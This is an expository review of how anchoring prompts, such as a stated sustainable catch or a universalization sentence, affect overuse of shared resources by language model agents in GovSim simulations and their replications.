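# Anchoring prompts and the overuse of shared resources by language model agents

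## Shared resources, language model agents and the kinds of anchor

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also work as an agent. It receives a description of a situation and returns a decision, which other software carries out. Several agents may share one resource. *Worse Together* (2026), a study of teams in which each user has their own agent, gives the examples of researchers who share a compute budget and developers who contribute to one code repository. It reports that separate agents often do worse than a single coordinator. In simulated fisheries and pastures, agents can take so much that the resource disappears.

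Researchers have tried anchoring prompts as a simple remedy for overuse. These prompts give the agent a reference point before it decides, such as the amount the group can safely take, in the hope that its decision will be close to that point. Whether this works, and whether it still works when other parts of the experiment change, depends a good deal on the type of dilemma the agents face and how they take in information.

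### The tragedy of the commons and Ostrom's reply

A common-pool resource is one that many people can use, but whatever one person takes is no longer available to the others. Fisheries, groundwater and grazing land are the usual examples. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, explained why users ruin such resources. On a pasture open to all, a herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, a gain of nearly +1. The extra grazing does comparable damage, but all the herdsmen share it, so he bears only a fraction of −1. He therefore gains by adding the animal and then another, and so does every other herdsman who does the same calculation. Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* credits the reasoning to William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist who asked in 1832 why the cattle on English commons were so "puny and stunted".

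Hardin proposed private property where a resource can be fenced, and elsewhere taxes, fees and prohibitions that the majority of those affected agree to. He had no faith in persuasion, and ruled out relying solely on "a verbal appeal to his sense of responsibility". His objection is directly relevant to anchoring prompts, which are only words, with no barrier or penalty to enforce them.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who received the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009, spent decades showing that Hardin's herdsmen are a special case. Her team reviewed hundreds of case studies of fisheries, irrigation systems and other shared resources, and found many groups that had sustained a resource for a long time under their own rules. The specific rules differed enormously, but the lasting systems tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, users who watched one another,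 and penalties that started low and rose for repeat offenders. In Nepal, irrigation systems run by farmers distributed water more equitably than those run by government agencies, and tended to produce more rice.

Ostrom also ran laboratory games with the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker. Eight players divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. The group did best with 36 tokens in the resource. Theory predicted that selfish players would together put in 64, and players who could not talk put in even more. Once players could talk face to face, their joint earnings rose a lot, even though their promises were not binding. Groups that talked and then adopted their own system of fines reached 90 percent of the best possible return.

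Ostrom found the pessimistic prediction roughly right, however, where people do not know one another and cannot communicate. Some experiments put language model agents in that position, while others let them communicate.

### A small example

In these situations, which game theorists call social dilemmas, each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. Suppose three herders share a pasture for a single season, and each animal is worth 12 minus the total number of animals on the grass, because crowding makes them thin. If every herder keeps two, there are six animals worth 6 each, and each herder earns 12. No other total earns the group more, so this is the social optimum.

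But a herder who expects the other two to keep two animals each can do better by keeping four. The eight animals are then worth 4 apiece, so that herder earns 16 and the others' earnings fall to 8 each. If all three respond to one another, they can settle at three animals each, with the nine animals worth 3 apiece and every herder earning 9. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a herder who alone switched to two or four animals would earn only 8. Each herder still earns a quarter less than if all three kept two.

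In the public goods game, players give to a shared pool instead of taking from it. The experimenter multiplies the contributions and divides the result equally among all players, whatever each contributed. The multiplier is greater than one, so the group gains from every token contributed, but smaller than the number of players, so the contributor gets back less than a token. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing and still receives a share of what the others contribute. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, relate the two kinds of game to Ostrom's distinction between problems of appropriation (how much users withdraw) and problems of provision (who contributes to building and upkeep).

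### When restraint pays a selfish player

The example above is a one-shot dilemma because the season has no later consequences. A selfish herder who calculates perfectly will still keep too many animals.

A renewable resource is different because whatever users leave behind grows. Suppose one person fishes alone on a pond of 30 fish, where the remaining stock grows by half each season, up to 30. Catching all 30 in the first season leaves nothing to catch later, while catching 10 each season leaves 20, which grow back to 30, and brings the total catch to 40 by the fourth season. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) likewise point out in *Cooperate or Collapse*, the paper that introduced the fishery simulation GovSim, that even a purely selfish agent with long-term aims has to weigh what it takes now against what it can take later.

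Company complicates the calculation, since a fish that one party spares may end up in another's net. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, built the classic model of this, in which both parties' catches change the stock that both will face next. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, extended it to strategies that depend on how the others have behaved so far. The simplest such strategy is a threat known as grim trigger: hold back as long as everyone else does, and if anyone grabs, take selfishly ever after. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) gives the condition under which the threat is enough:

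$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}$$

Here $R$ is the payoff from a round of cooperation, $T$ the payoff from the one round of grabbing, and $P$ the payoff from each round after cooperation has collapsed. The discount factor $\delta$ is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. If the three herders met every season on a pasture that always recovered in full, $R$ would be 12, $T$ would be 16 and $P$ would be 9, and the condition would be $\delta \ge 4/7$. A herder who values next season's income at at least about 57 percent of this season's has reason to hold back.

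A known last round undoes this cooperation. In that round, nobody has future cooperation to protect, so everyone takes as much as they can. Since everyone can foresee that, nobody has a reason to hold back in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) explains that it applies to renewable resources too. Players can sustain cooperation with no end date if they are patient enough, and few enough for the resource's rate of growth, but cooperation breaks down if the end date is fixed. Grim trigger is also brittle, because a naturally poor season can look like cheating and end cooperation for good. Ostrom's team found no group that used it in the field cases they coded.

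A successful anchoring prompt would mean different things in the two settings. An agent that ruins a renewable resource may have failed to work out the consequences. A prompt that supplies the sustainable limit, the most the group can take in one round without leaving less for the next, could then correct the agent's arithmetic without making it any less selfish. In a one-shot dilemma there is no such mistake to correct. An agent that takes less than its own best reply is giving up income, either because the prompt has led it to give some weight to the group's interest or because its answers drift towards whatever number appears in the text.

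### What the agent reads

Each time a language model must make a decision in these games, a program assembles a text (the prompt), sends it to the model and extracts the decision from the reply. The prompt that Piatti and colleagues print begins by giving the model the role of John, who fishes a lake with four named others. It then sets out the rules, including how the fish reproduce and each fisherman's goal, which is to optimize his income in the long run. After the rules, it gives a date and a list of John's "key memories", which at first contains only one line, on how many fish are in the lake. The prompt ends with the question of how many tons to catch this month, a request to think step by step, and an instruction on where to put the final figure. The program reads that figure, removes all five catches from the lake, lets the remaining fish multiply, and adds what happened to the next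 month's prompt.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so John's catch in March can respond to something Kate did or said in February only if the March prompt includes a line about it. Experimenters differ in what they carry over from earlier calls. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent the rules, its current wealth and feedback on the previous round. Every three rounds they also had it summarize its recent reasoning, and they included the summary in later prompts. Montero-Porras and colleagues carried nothing over, because each of their games consists of one decision.

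An anchor reaches the agent in the same text as the rules. It can affect later rounds only if the program inserts it again or if its effects remain in the history, for instance as a series of small catches. Even John's selfishness depends partly on wording, since the prompt gives him the goal of pursuing income. It is therefore hard to change only the anchor in these experiments, as a few extra words may also change what the model takes the game to be about.

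### Anchors in the strict sense, and their neighbours

In psychology, anchoring means that people's estimates stay too close to a starting value. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. People can also produce the anchor themselves. High school students with five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while others who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. On Tversky and Kahneman's account, people multiply the first few terms and then adjust upwards by far too little.

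Language models show similar effects. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured how numerical anchors shift the probabilities that six open models assign to possible answers. The probabilities mostly moved towards the anchor, though the size of the shift varied a lot between models. Research summarized in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) suggests that models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), no level of deliberation reduced anchoring. Adding one line that told the model to restate every number in the prompt lowered it slightly on all five test questions, but the result was just short of statistical significance (p = .057).

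Anchoring is harder to identify in fisheries than with a wheel of fortune. The wheel's number is uninformative, so any movement towards it is an error, but a correct sustainable limit is useful information, and an agent that moves towards it may be reasoning well. Researchers can distinguish anchoring from good reasoning by also testing figures that no sensible player would choose. If the agent moves towards those just as strongly, it is following the number whether or not it is useful.

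The phrase "anchoring prompt" has no settled definition. *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (2024) uses "anchoring" to mean scaling the influence of a chosen passage while the model writes code. In *AnchorOPT* (2025), the anchors are tokens, the units of text a model works with, and their values are learned in training. The "focal anchoring prompt" in *MIRROR* (2026) only selects which parts of a reference solution get extra weight in training, and the finished model never receives it. None of these uses concerns shared resources. For an agent in a commons, the useful meaning is text that supplies a reference point before the decision, which is close to the meaning in psychology.

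The simplest reference point is a number, such as the sustainable limit or a default, which is a value already filled in that the agent may keep or change. Montero-Porras and colleagues study defaults.

Other players' behaviour can also act as an anchor. Hu and colleagues placed scripted companions, called anchoring agents, in a public goods game. These companions contribute everything they have in every round, and the other agents learn of it only through the feedback in their prompts. Hu and colleagues connect the idea to Tversky and Kahneman, and to older research on how a consistent minority can sway a human group. Unlike a number used as an anchor, a companion also changes the game itself. One who contributes everything enlarges the pool, and one who catches fewer fish leaves more in the lake, so the group's results can improve even if the other agents behave exactly as before.

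Other prompts state a principle, tell a story or prescribe an attitude. In *The Power of Stories*, for example, Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues primed agents with narratives before a public goods game. Such prompts are not anchors in the strict sense, because they contain no quantity or observed behaviour for the decision to drift towards. They are still the natural comparison, because they are equally short and aim at the same result. If a moral principle with no figure in it protects a fishery as well as a stated limit does, the figure was probably not what made the limit work.

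In practice, one prompt can combine more than one kind of anchor. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to GovSim that relies on universalization, which means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. The sentence also gives agents the sustainable limit, telling them that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than that amount. If agents do better after reading it, the cause could be the principle, the number, or both.

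### What robustness means

Comparing agents that have an anchor with a baseline, the same experiment without it, can establish an effect for one model, one wording and one group. The effect is robust if it survives changes such as another model, a paraphrase, a greedy member in the group, more rounds, or a pasture instead of a lake. This needs testing because Montero-Porras and colleagues found that a model could follow a default under one phrasing and almost ignore it under a trivial rewording. They concluded that susceptibility is a property of the prompt and model together.

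A transfer test is a more demanding check. The agents enter a new situation without the anchor, and the experimenter measures how much of its effect persists. The agents can carry over only text. Hu and colleagues, for instance, kept only each agent's final summary of its beliefs. An agent that returns to selfish play in such a test may never have adopted a cooperative norm, or the norm may have been missing from its summary.

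## Telling agents the sustainable limit: the GovSim experiments of 2024

The most direct way to anchor agents in a fishery is to tell them the sustainable limit. Piatti and colleagues tested this in GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which they built to find out whether groups of language model agents can sustain a shared resource on their own. Most groups failed, but many of those succeeded when the researchers added one sentence giving the limit. The number that succeeded depended heavily on the model and on whether the resource was fish, grass or clean water.

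### A month at the lake

Five agents, all running on the same language model, share a lake that starts at its capacity of 100 tons of fish. Each month begins with a harvest, in which every agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons and the program carries out all five choices at once. If the choices add up to more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish ton by ton at random until none are left.

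The agents then meet to talk. A mayor with scripted lines announces how much each agent caught, so an agent that took too much cannot hide it. The agents can discuss whatever they like, and each speaker either ends the conversation or chooses who talks next. Afterwards, each agent notes what it needs to remember for later harvests.

At the end of each month the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and nobody can catch anything more. Otherwise the run ends after twelve months. The agents' rules do not state this limit and mention only income "in the long run over many months", so the agents cannot use backward induction from a known last month.

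Two other versions use the same arithmetic with a different story. In the pasture version, shepherds decide how many flocks to send to 100 hectares of common grass, and each flock eats one hectare. In the pollution version, factory owners on a river decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1 percent of the water. The remaining grass or clean water doubles every month, as the fish do. An agent that reasoned only from the numbers would behave the same way in all three versions.

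### The limit and the metrics

Piatti and colleagues define the sustainable limit in month $t$ as

$$f(t) = \max\{x \mid g\,(h(t) - x) \ge h(t)\}$$

where $h(t)$ is the stock at the start of the month, $x$ is the amount taken and $g$ is the growth factor. Since the stock doubles, $g$ is 2 and the condition becomes $x \le h(t)/2$. The group can always take half. With a full lake that is 50 tons, or 10 for each agent.

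If all five agents each take 10 tons a month, the stock falls from 100 tons to 50 and doubles back to 100, and after a year each agent has caught 120 tons. If they take 12 each, the first month's catch of 60 leaves 40 tons, which double to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons, but only 40 are left, so they empty the lake. By then each has caught 32 tons on average, compared with 30 if they had taken 10 a month. They catch nothing in the remaining nine months, so each ends the year with 88 tons less than it would have caught at 10 a month.

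The group could have recovered if it had noticed in time. With 80 tons in the lake, the sustainable limit was 40 tons, or 8 per agent, and catching 6 each for a month would have brought the stock back to 100.

The main measure of success is the survival rate, the share of runs in which the resource lasts all twelve months. Survival time is the number of months it lasts, and a group that empties the lake immediately still scores one month. Gain is the average total catch per agent, at most 120. Efficiency compares the group's whole catch with the most it could have taken sustainably:

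$$u = 1 - \frac{\max\left(0,\; T f(0) - \sum_{t} R^t\right)}{T f(0)}$$

Here $T$ is twelve months, $f(0)$ is the initial limit of 50 tons, and $R^t$ is the group's catch in month $t$, so the benchmark is 600 tons. A group that empties the lake in the first month catches 100 tons, an efficiency of 16.7 percent. Equality is 100 percent when all agents have caught the same amount. Over-usage is the percentage of individual harvest decisions that exceed the limit.

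### How the models did without help

Piatti and colleagues say they tested fifteen models, although their full tables list sixteen. They ran each model five times in each version, with a different random seed each time. The models date from 2023 and the first half of 2024, so their scores provide little evidence of what current models can do.

Eleven of the sixteen models never kept a resource going for twelve months, and nine of those eleven usually exhausted it in the first month. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, at 53.3 percent (8 of 15 runs). The resource lasted the full twelve months in 7 runs with Claude-3 Opus, 6 with GPT-4-turbo, 3 with Qwen-110B and 1 with the original GPT-4.

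These totals combine three versions with very different results. GPT-4o survived all five runs in the fishery but only one on the pasture and two on the river. GPT-4-turbo survived all five in the fishery, none on the pasture and one on the river. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because an agent has to track only one quantity, the fish, whereas a shepherd has to relate sheep to grass. That explanation fits the two GPT models but not Claude-3 Opus, which survived four runs on the pasture, three in the fishery and none on the river. Changing the story can therefore determine whether a group cooperates, even without an anchor.

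Agents can also survive but waste much of the resource by taking too little. In the fishery, GPT-4o's agents each caught only 71 of a possible 120 tons.

### What conversation added

To test whether talking helped, Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion phase for four of the better models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude-3 Opus and Qwen-110B. The share of harvest decisions above the limit was on average 21 percentage points lower with discussion than without it. It was lower in all three versions for every model except Qwen-110B, for which it was not lower in any.

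The effect on survival is much less clear. The resource lasted longer with discussion in five pairings, longer without it in five others, and the full year either way in the remaining two. On average, discussion added about one month, a difference that would arise by chance roughly one time in nine. For Claude-3 Opus, the effect reversed between scenarios. Its groups lasted 10.2 months on the pasture with discussion and 2.3 without, but 1.0 month on the river with discussion and 3.8 without. Discussion made the agents less greedy and their catches slightly more equal, but the evidence that it helped the resource last longer is weak.

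GPT-4 classified about 62 percent of the agents' utterances as negotiation. One of the researchers checked 100 utterances by hand and agreed with GPT-4's labels for 72 of them. Agents that had caught more than the others tended to avoid the subject instead of arguing for a larger share.

Conversation also comes too late for the weakest models, because the agents first meet after the first harvest, when their lake is already empty. A sentence in the prompt has the advantage that agents read it before they catch anything.

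### Knowing the limit and using it

Agents might overfish because they cannot work out the limit. To check this, Piatti and colleagues wrote four tests of 150 questions each, with different numbers in every question. In one test, the model had to calculate how much of the resource would be left next month if every agent took a given amount. In another, it chose its own catch, as in the simulation, and any sustainable amount counted as correct. In the last two, it had to find the largest catch per agent that would keep the stock from shrinking. The model was told in one of these that all agents would catch the same amount, but had to assume this in the other.

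Scores on the last of these tests correlated strongly with survival time across models (0.83). This suggests that groups survive when their members can think through what everyone's catches add up to. But a correlation across so few models is hard to interpret, because a model good at this test is usually better at most other things too.

Llama-3-70B does not fit the simple explanation well. On the fishery questions, it found the limit every time when the question stated that catches were equal, and 76 percent of the time when it did not. But when asked how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount only 4 percent of the time, and in the simulation its groups emptied the lake in the first month of every run. It could do the calculation but did not apply it to its own harvest, even though the prompt asked it to think step by step. GPT-4o had a milder form of the same problem. It found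 the limit on all 150 fishery questions that left out the equal-catch assumption, but chose a sustainable catch on only 53 percent. Telling models like these the limit when they choose their catch should help a lot, and it did.

### The universalization line

Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to the memories that agents read when choosing their harvest. In the fishery, they added that, given the current situation, "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population ...". They treat this as a prompt to universalize.

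The sentence gives a consequence and a number, and leaves the agent to decide how to act on them. It contains no moral instruction, such as to be fair or to take less. It also omits the case that would tempt a selfish agent, in which one agent takes more while the others hold back.

The notation leaves some doubt about which number the agents saw. Piatti and colleagues define F as the limit $f(t)$, which has to be the group's 50 tons in their efficiency formula. But a warning against everyone taking more than 50 tons would have been badly misleading, since five agents catching 20 tons each would already empty the lake. In the appendix, the pasture and pollution sentences use the figure 10, which is one agent's share of the limit when the resource is full. The fishery sentence has only the letter F, but the results also suggest 10. When the prompt included the sentence, GPT-4-turbo's agents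 caught exactly 120 tons each in every fishery run, or 10 tons a month.

The over-usage metric must also refer to the share. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. All five agents took 20 tons in the first month, and the metric counted every catch as excessive.

This matters because an agent that sees its own share can copy the figure straight into its answer without understanding anything about the lake. If it saw the group's limit instead, it would have to divide by five, and so at least take the other four agents into account.

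### What the line changed

Averaged over models and versions, the resource lasted about 4 months longer with the added line. Each agent took 29 more units over the run, and efficiency rose by 24 percentage points. The number of model and version pairings that survived all five runs rose from 2 to 12 out of 42.

The average is a poor guide to any single model, as the following survival times show. (GPT-4-turbo appears in the appendix as "GPT-4" in this part of the experiment, and Claude-3 Opus is missing from it.)

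| Model | Fishery, months without → with the line | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 → 4.4 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 5.8 | 1.0 → 8.2 |
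| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12.0 | 3.2 → 12.0 | 3.6 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 → 12.0 | 2.0 → 10.4 | 5.8 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 12.0 | 9.2 → 12.0 |

Only Qwen-110B and GPT-4o survived every run in all three versions, and Llama-2-13B did not improve in any of them. For some other models, the effect depended on the version. Llama-3-70B went from immediate collapse to surviving a full year in the fishery, but still collapsed immediately on the pasture, and Mixtral-8x7B did nearly the same. On average, the line added 5.1 months of survival in the fishery, 3.8 on the pasture and 3.1 on the river.

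It is hard to know how much of this comes from the setting, because the wording changed too. The pasture sentence refers to each shepherd taking more than a certain number of flocks, "consuming 10 hectares of grass", and the fishery version has no equivalent phrase. A weaker model might have had trouble with the sheep, the grass or the wording of the sentence. The experiment didn't test paraphrases within a single version, which could have separated these possibilities.

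GPT-4o's groups in the fishery survived even without the line. With it, their agents' catches rose from 71 to 117 tons each over the year, or from about 6 tons a month to nearly 10. The line therefore raised careful agents' catches towards the stated figure, as well as lowering those of greedy agents. This could be anchoring or simply good use of the information, since 10 tons each is the best monthly catch for the whole group and the experimenters did not try a wrong number.

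Not every model copied the figure. With the line in their prompts, Llama-3-70B's agents survived every fishery run but averaged less than 7 tons a month, and about 5 percent of their harvest decisions still exceeded the limit.

Later work supports the basic result. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* largely reproduced the findings on model size. Curvo and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini lasted one month in the fishery without the line and twelve with it, while DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from the end of 2024, lasted the full year either way. *Reproducibility Study*, which used small open models, attributes the gain mainly to the number rather than the moral principle.

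None of the 2024 runs tested whether the effect would last if the line were removed after a few months. Piatti and colleagues kept the line in place throughout, so the agents read the limit every month and did not have to remember it. Without the line, the agents' notes and conversations could in principle carry a 10-ton rule forward.

### Where the idea of universalization comes from

The line has its origin in research on how people make moral judgments, and Max Kleiman-Weiner worked on both. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, wanted to explain why people object to acts that do no harm by themselves, such as one person failing to vote. Their proposal is that people imagine what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. (The "felt free" is important. If everyone became a dentist, society would fall apart, but everyone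 is already free to become one and few people want to.)

They tested this with a story about a lake where twenty vacationers fish sustainably. A new hook goes on sale that catches many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out by the end of the summer. One vacationer, John, wants to use it. In one version, none of the others are interested. In another, all of them would like to use it, but each has decided not to because of the fish. In both versions, John knows he will be the only user, so his hook will do no damage.

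Participants' judgments depended on whether others were interested in using the hook, even though the actual consequences were the same in both cases. When nobody else was interested, 76 percent found it acceptable for John to use the hook, compared with 44 percent when everyone was. Participants might have been responding to a social norm among the others who refrained, so a follow-up kept the others' reasons for refraining the same and changed only whether wide use of the hook would harm the fish. John's action was acceptable to 93 percent when wide use would not harm the fish, compared with 51 percent when it would.

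Levine and colleagues express the idea as a formula for the probability that someone finds an action acceptable:

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\tau\,(U(0) - U(n_i)) + \beta}}$$

$U(0)$ is how well things go overall if nobody acts, and $U(n_i)$ is how well they go if all $n_i$ interested people act. The parameter $\tau$ sets how strongly the difference counts, and $\beta$ is a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. If letting everyone act would ruin the fishery, $U(n_i)$ is far below $U(0)$, the exponent becomes large, and the probability of approval falls towards zero.

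Only a minority clearly reasoned in this way. When the same people judged several stories with different numbers of interested vacationers, 55 percent always approved of John's action and 18 percent always disapproved. The other 27 percent changed their answers, mostly around the point at which the fish would start to suffer. These figures exclude half of the 700 people recruited, who failed the control questions, so the share among people in general could be different. Children aged 4 to 11 showed a weaker form of the pattern with a story about taking stones from a path, though about four in five of those who heard both versions of the story gave the same answer to each.

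A later review, *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025), groups universalization with other ways of working out what everyone could agree to. GovSim agents plausibly need to do this, but the studies of people give only limited support for the prompt line. Participants in those studies judged whether somebody else's action was acceptable. They did not harvest anything, and nobody measured whether thinking about universalization made them take less.

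The situations also differ in that one extra hook is harmless, whereas in GovSim, once every agent is taking its full share of 10 tons, a single extra ton leaves two fewer in the lake next month. Ordinary reasoning about consequences is therefore enough to show an agent in GovSim that overfishing does damage, without universalization.

### The greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues also tested whether cooperation survives the arrival of a selfish agent. Four agents managed the resource for three months, which gave them time to settle on sustainable habits. A fifth then joined without having seen any of this. Its prompt described a newcomer who wanted to expand a business, did not care whether any fish remained, and was willing to break rules to make money.

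Compared with GPT-4o's baseline, the survival rate fell from 53.3 percent (8 of 15 runs) to 33.3 percent (5 of 15), and the average survival time fell from 9.3 to 6.6 months. The average gain per agent fell by almost half, from 66.0 to 34.8 units, and equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7 percent. Fifteen runs per condition are too few to be confident about the size of the fall in the survival rate.

All five runs that survived the year were in the fishery. In one fishery run, the newcomer, Luke, caught 40 of the group's 80 tons. When John brought this up, Luke admitted he had been aggressive and offered to discuss a more balanced plan. The pasture lasted 4.4 months on average and the river 3.4, so both collapsed very soon after the newcomer arrived.

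The comparison is imperfect because the prompts of the original four agents also changed. Each now included the line "You care about your village and its people", which was missing from the baseline. This may have made them more cooperative, in which case the figures understate the damage the newcomer did. It is also unclear which model was used. Piatti and colleagues name GPT-4o, but the baseline they list for the fishery matches GPT-4-turbo's results, and the conversation with Luke is labelled GPT-4.

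These runs used the baseline prompts plus the descriptions of villager and newcomer, without the universalization line. They test habits that the agents had formed through their own harvests and discussions, and don't show whether a stated limit would have worked any better. The line might have restrained the newcomer, or at least given the villagers a specific number to insist on. But the villagers would still have had no way to stop an agent that ignored it. Later experiments with greedy outsiders also tried rules that the simulation enforces.

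## Replications that separate the number from the moral principle

The sentence that helped many GovSim groups in 2024 combined a moral idea with a number, the sustainable limit. If the moral idea helped, it should also help with resources whose limits nobody has calculated. But if the groups needed the number, someone has to calculate the limit first and put it in every prompt.

Three teams have since repeated and extended the GovSim experiments. One kept the number and the moral principle together in the prompt, while the other two compared prompts with and without explicit limits. These comparisons suggest that the number has more effect than the principle, at least for small or older models.

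### Four versions of one sentence

Separating the two ingredients takes four conditions. These wordings would do:

| | Without the number | With the number |
|---|---|---|
| Without the principle | Nothing added (the baseline) | "The sustainable catch this month is 10 tons per fisherman." |
| With the principle | "Before you decide, ask what would happen if everybody fished as you do." | The GovSim line |

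Let $y_{np}$ be the average survival time, where $n$ is 1 if the prompt includes the number and $p$ is 1 if it includes the principle. The number alone adds $y_{10}-y_{00}$ months and the principle alone adds $y_{01}-y_{00}$. The interaction is the part of the combined effect that these two don't account for:

$$I = y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}$$

With GPT-4o-mini, Curvo and colleagues measured only the baseline, $y_{00}=1$, and the full line, $y_{11}=12$. Those two results can't show whether the increase came from the number alone or the principle alone ($I=0$ in both cases), whether either one would have been enough ($I=-11$), or whether agents needed both ($I=11$).

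Survival time is also a limited measure because it can't exceed twelve months. If the number alone sustains the fish population all year, adding the principle can't increase survival time, even if it makes agents more careful. Catch sizes are more informative because they can still show that change.

Besides the number and the principle, the line contains a forecast that the fish population will shrink. A strict experiment would vary the forecast too, and would include a wrong number to check whether the agents are copying the number they are given. The experiments with pre-filled figures are also relevant to that question.

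### The fishery again, with more models

Curvo and colleagues had about 70 hours of computing time, so they repeated only the fishery, with three runs per model with the line and three without. (They also justified this choice by saying that the original study had tried universalization only in the fishery, but its results cover the pasture and the river too.)

| Model | Months without → with the line | Tons caught per agent, without → with |
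|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 → 1.0 | 30 → 20 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 → 2.3 | 25 → 26 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 → 6.7 | 27 → 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 → 7.7 | 26 → 61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 → 12.0 | 23 → 66 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 → 12.0 | 29 → 89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 → 12.0 | 20 → 120 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 71 → 116 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 119 → 120 |

The general pattern matches the original study, but three runs are very few for the models with intermediate results. One of the three Qwen2.5-7B runs lasted the year, and the reported average and spread are consistent with runs of 1, 10 and 12 months. The paper's text describes this model as doing worse with the line, but its table shows otherwise.

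With the line, GPT-4o-mini's agents each caught exactly 120 tons, or 10 a month, which looks like copying. Llama-3-8B's agents averaged about 5.5 tons a month and GPT-3.5's about 7.4. Because the line is a warning against taking more than the limit, these agents may have read the figure as a ceiling and stayed well under it. The number could be responsible for all three results, but copying doesn't explain all of them.

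Without the line, each GPT-4o-mini agent took 20 tons at the start, exactly a fifth of the lake. The agents probably divided all the fish equally, when they should have divided only the half they could sustainably catch. Their equality score was 100 percent, so an appeal to fairness would have had nothing to correct. A universalization prompt with no number might have helped, but only if the agents had multiplied 20 by five and noticed that no fish would be left.

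DeepSeek-V3's agents made neither mistake. They each caught 119 of a possible 120 tons without the line, so they must have found the limit themselves.

### Japanese instructions and a house full of trash

Curvo and colleagues also changed the language and the resource. Neither test included the line, so they show how stable the models' behaviour is without it, but not whether a stated limit would still work after the same changes.

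Curvo and colleagues had expected Japanese instructions to encourage cooperation, because Japanese culture emphasizes group harmony. DeepSeek-V3's groups again lasted the year, GPT-4o's lasted 11 months, and GPT-4o-mini's collapsed in the first month as before. The researchers conclude that the language made no significant difference. That seems right for survival, but the catches changed quite a lot. DeepSeek-V3's agents caught 86 tons each instead of 119, while GPT-4o's caught 87 instead of 71. The Japanese results have no measure of spread, so some of this could be chance. The translation was also done partly by machine, and no native speaker checked it.

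In the other test, trash piles up in a shared house, and the agents have to spend time and effort removing it before the house becomes unlivable. Most models that had overfished the lake kept the house livable for twelve months. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and both sizes of Llama-3 did so in every run, although none of them had sustained the fishery for more than two months without the line in the prompt.

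Curvo and colleagues relate this to loss aversion, the tendency to take more trouble to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. A simpler explanation is that some models tend to name large numbers. That habit would look greedy in the fishing version, where taking too many fish ruins the lake, and public-spirited in the trash version, where removing a lot of trash helps everybody.

The trash runs also show agents setting a number for themselves. In one run, DeepSeek-V3's agents agreed to remove at least 15 units each. By the sixth meeting they had all fallen short, removing between 7 and 14, so they lowered the target to 12 and discussed a rota for the extra work.

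### One careless agent among careful ones

Curvo and colleagues then put different models at the same lake, again without the line. DeepSeek-V3's agents harvested 10 tons in the first round and GPT-4o-mini's harvested 20. The agents could not talk to each other until that round's harvest was over.

| Group of five | Runs that lasted the year | Average months | Tons per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | All | 12.0 | 96 |
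| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | One in three | 6.3 | 43 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.0 | 24 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.3 | 24 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | None | 3.7 | 32 |

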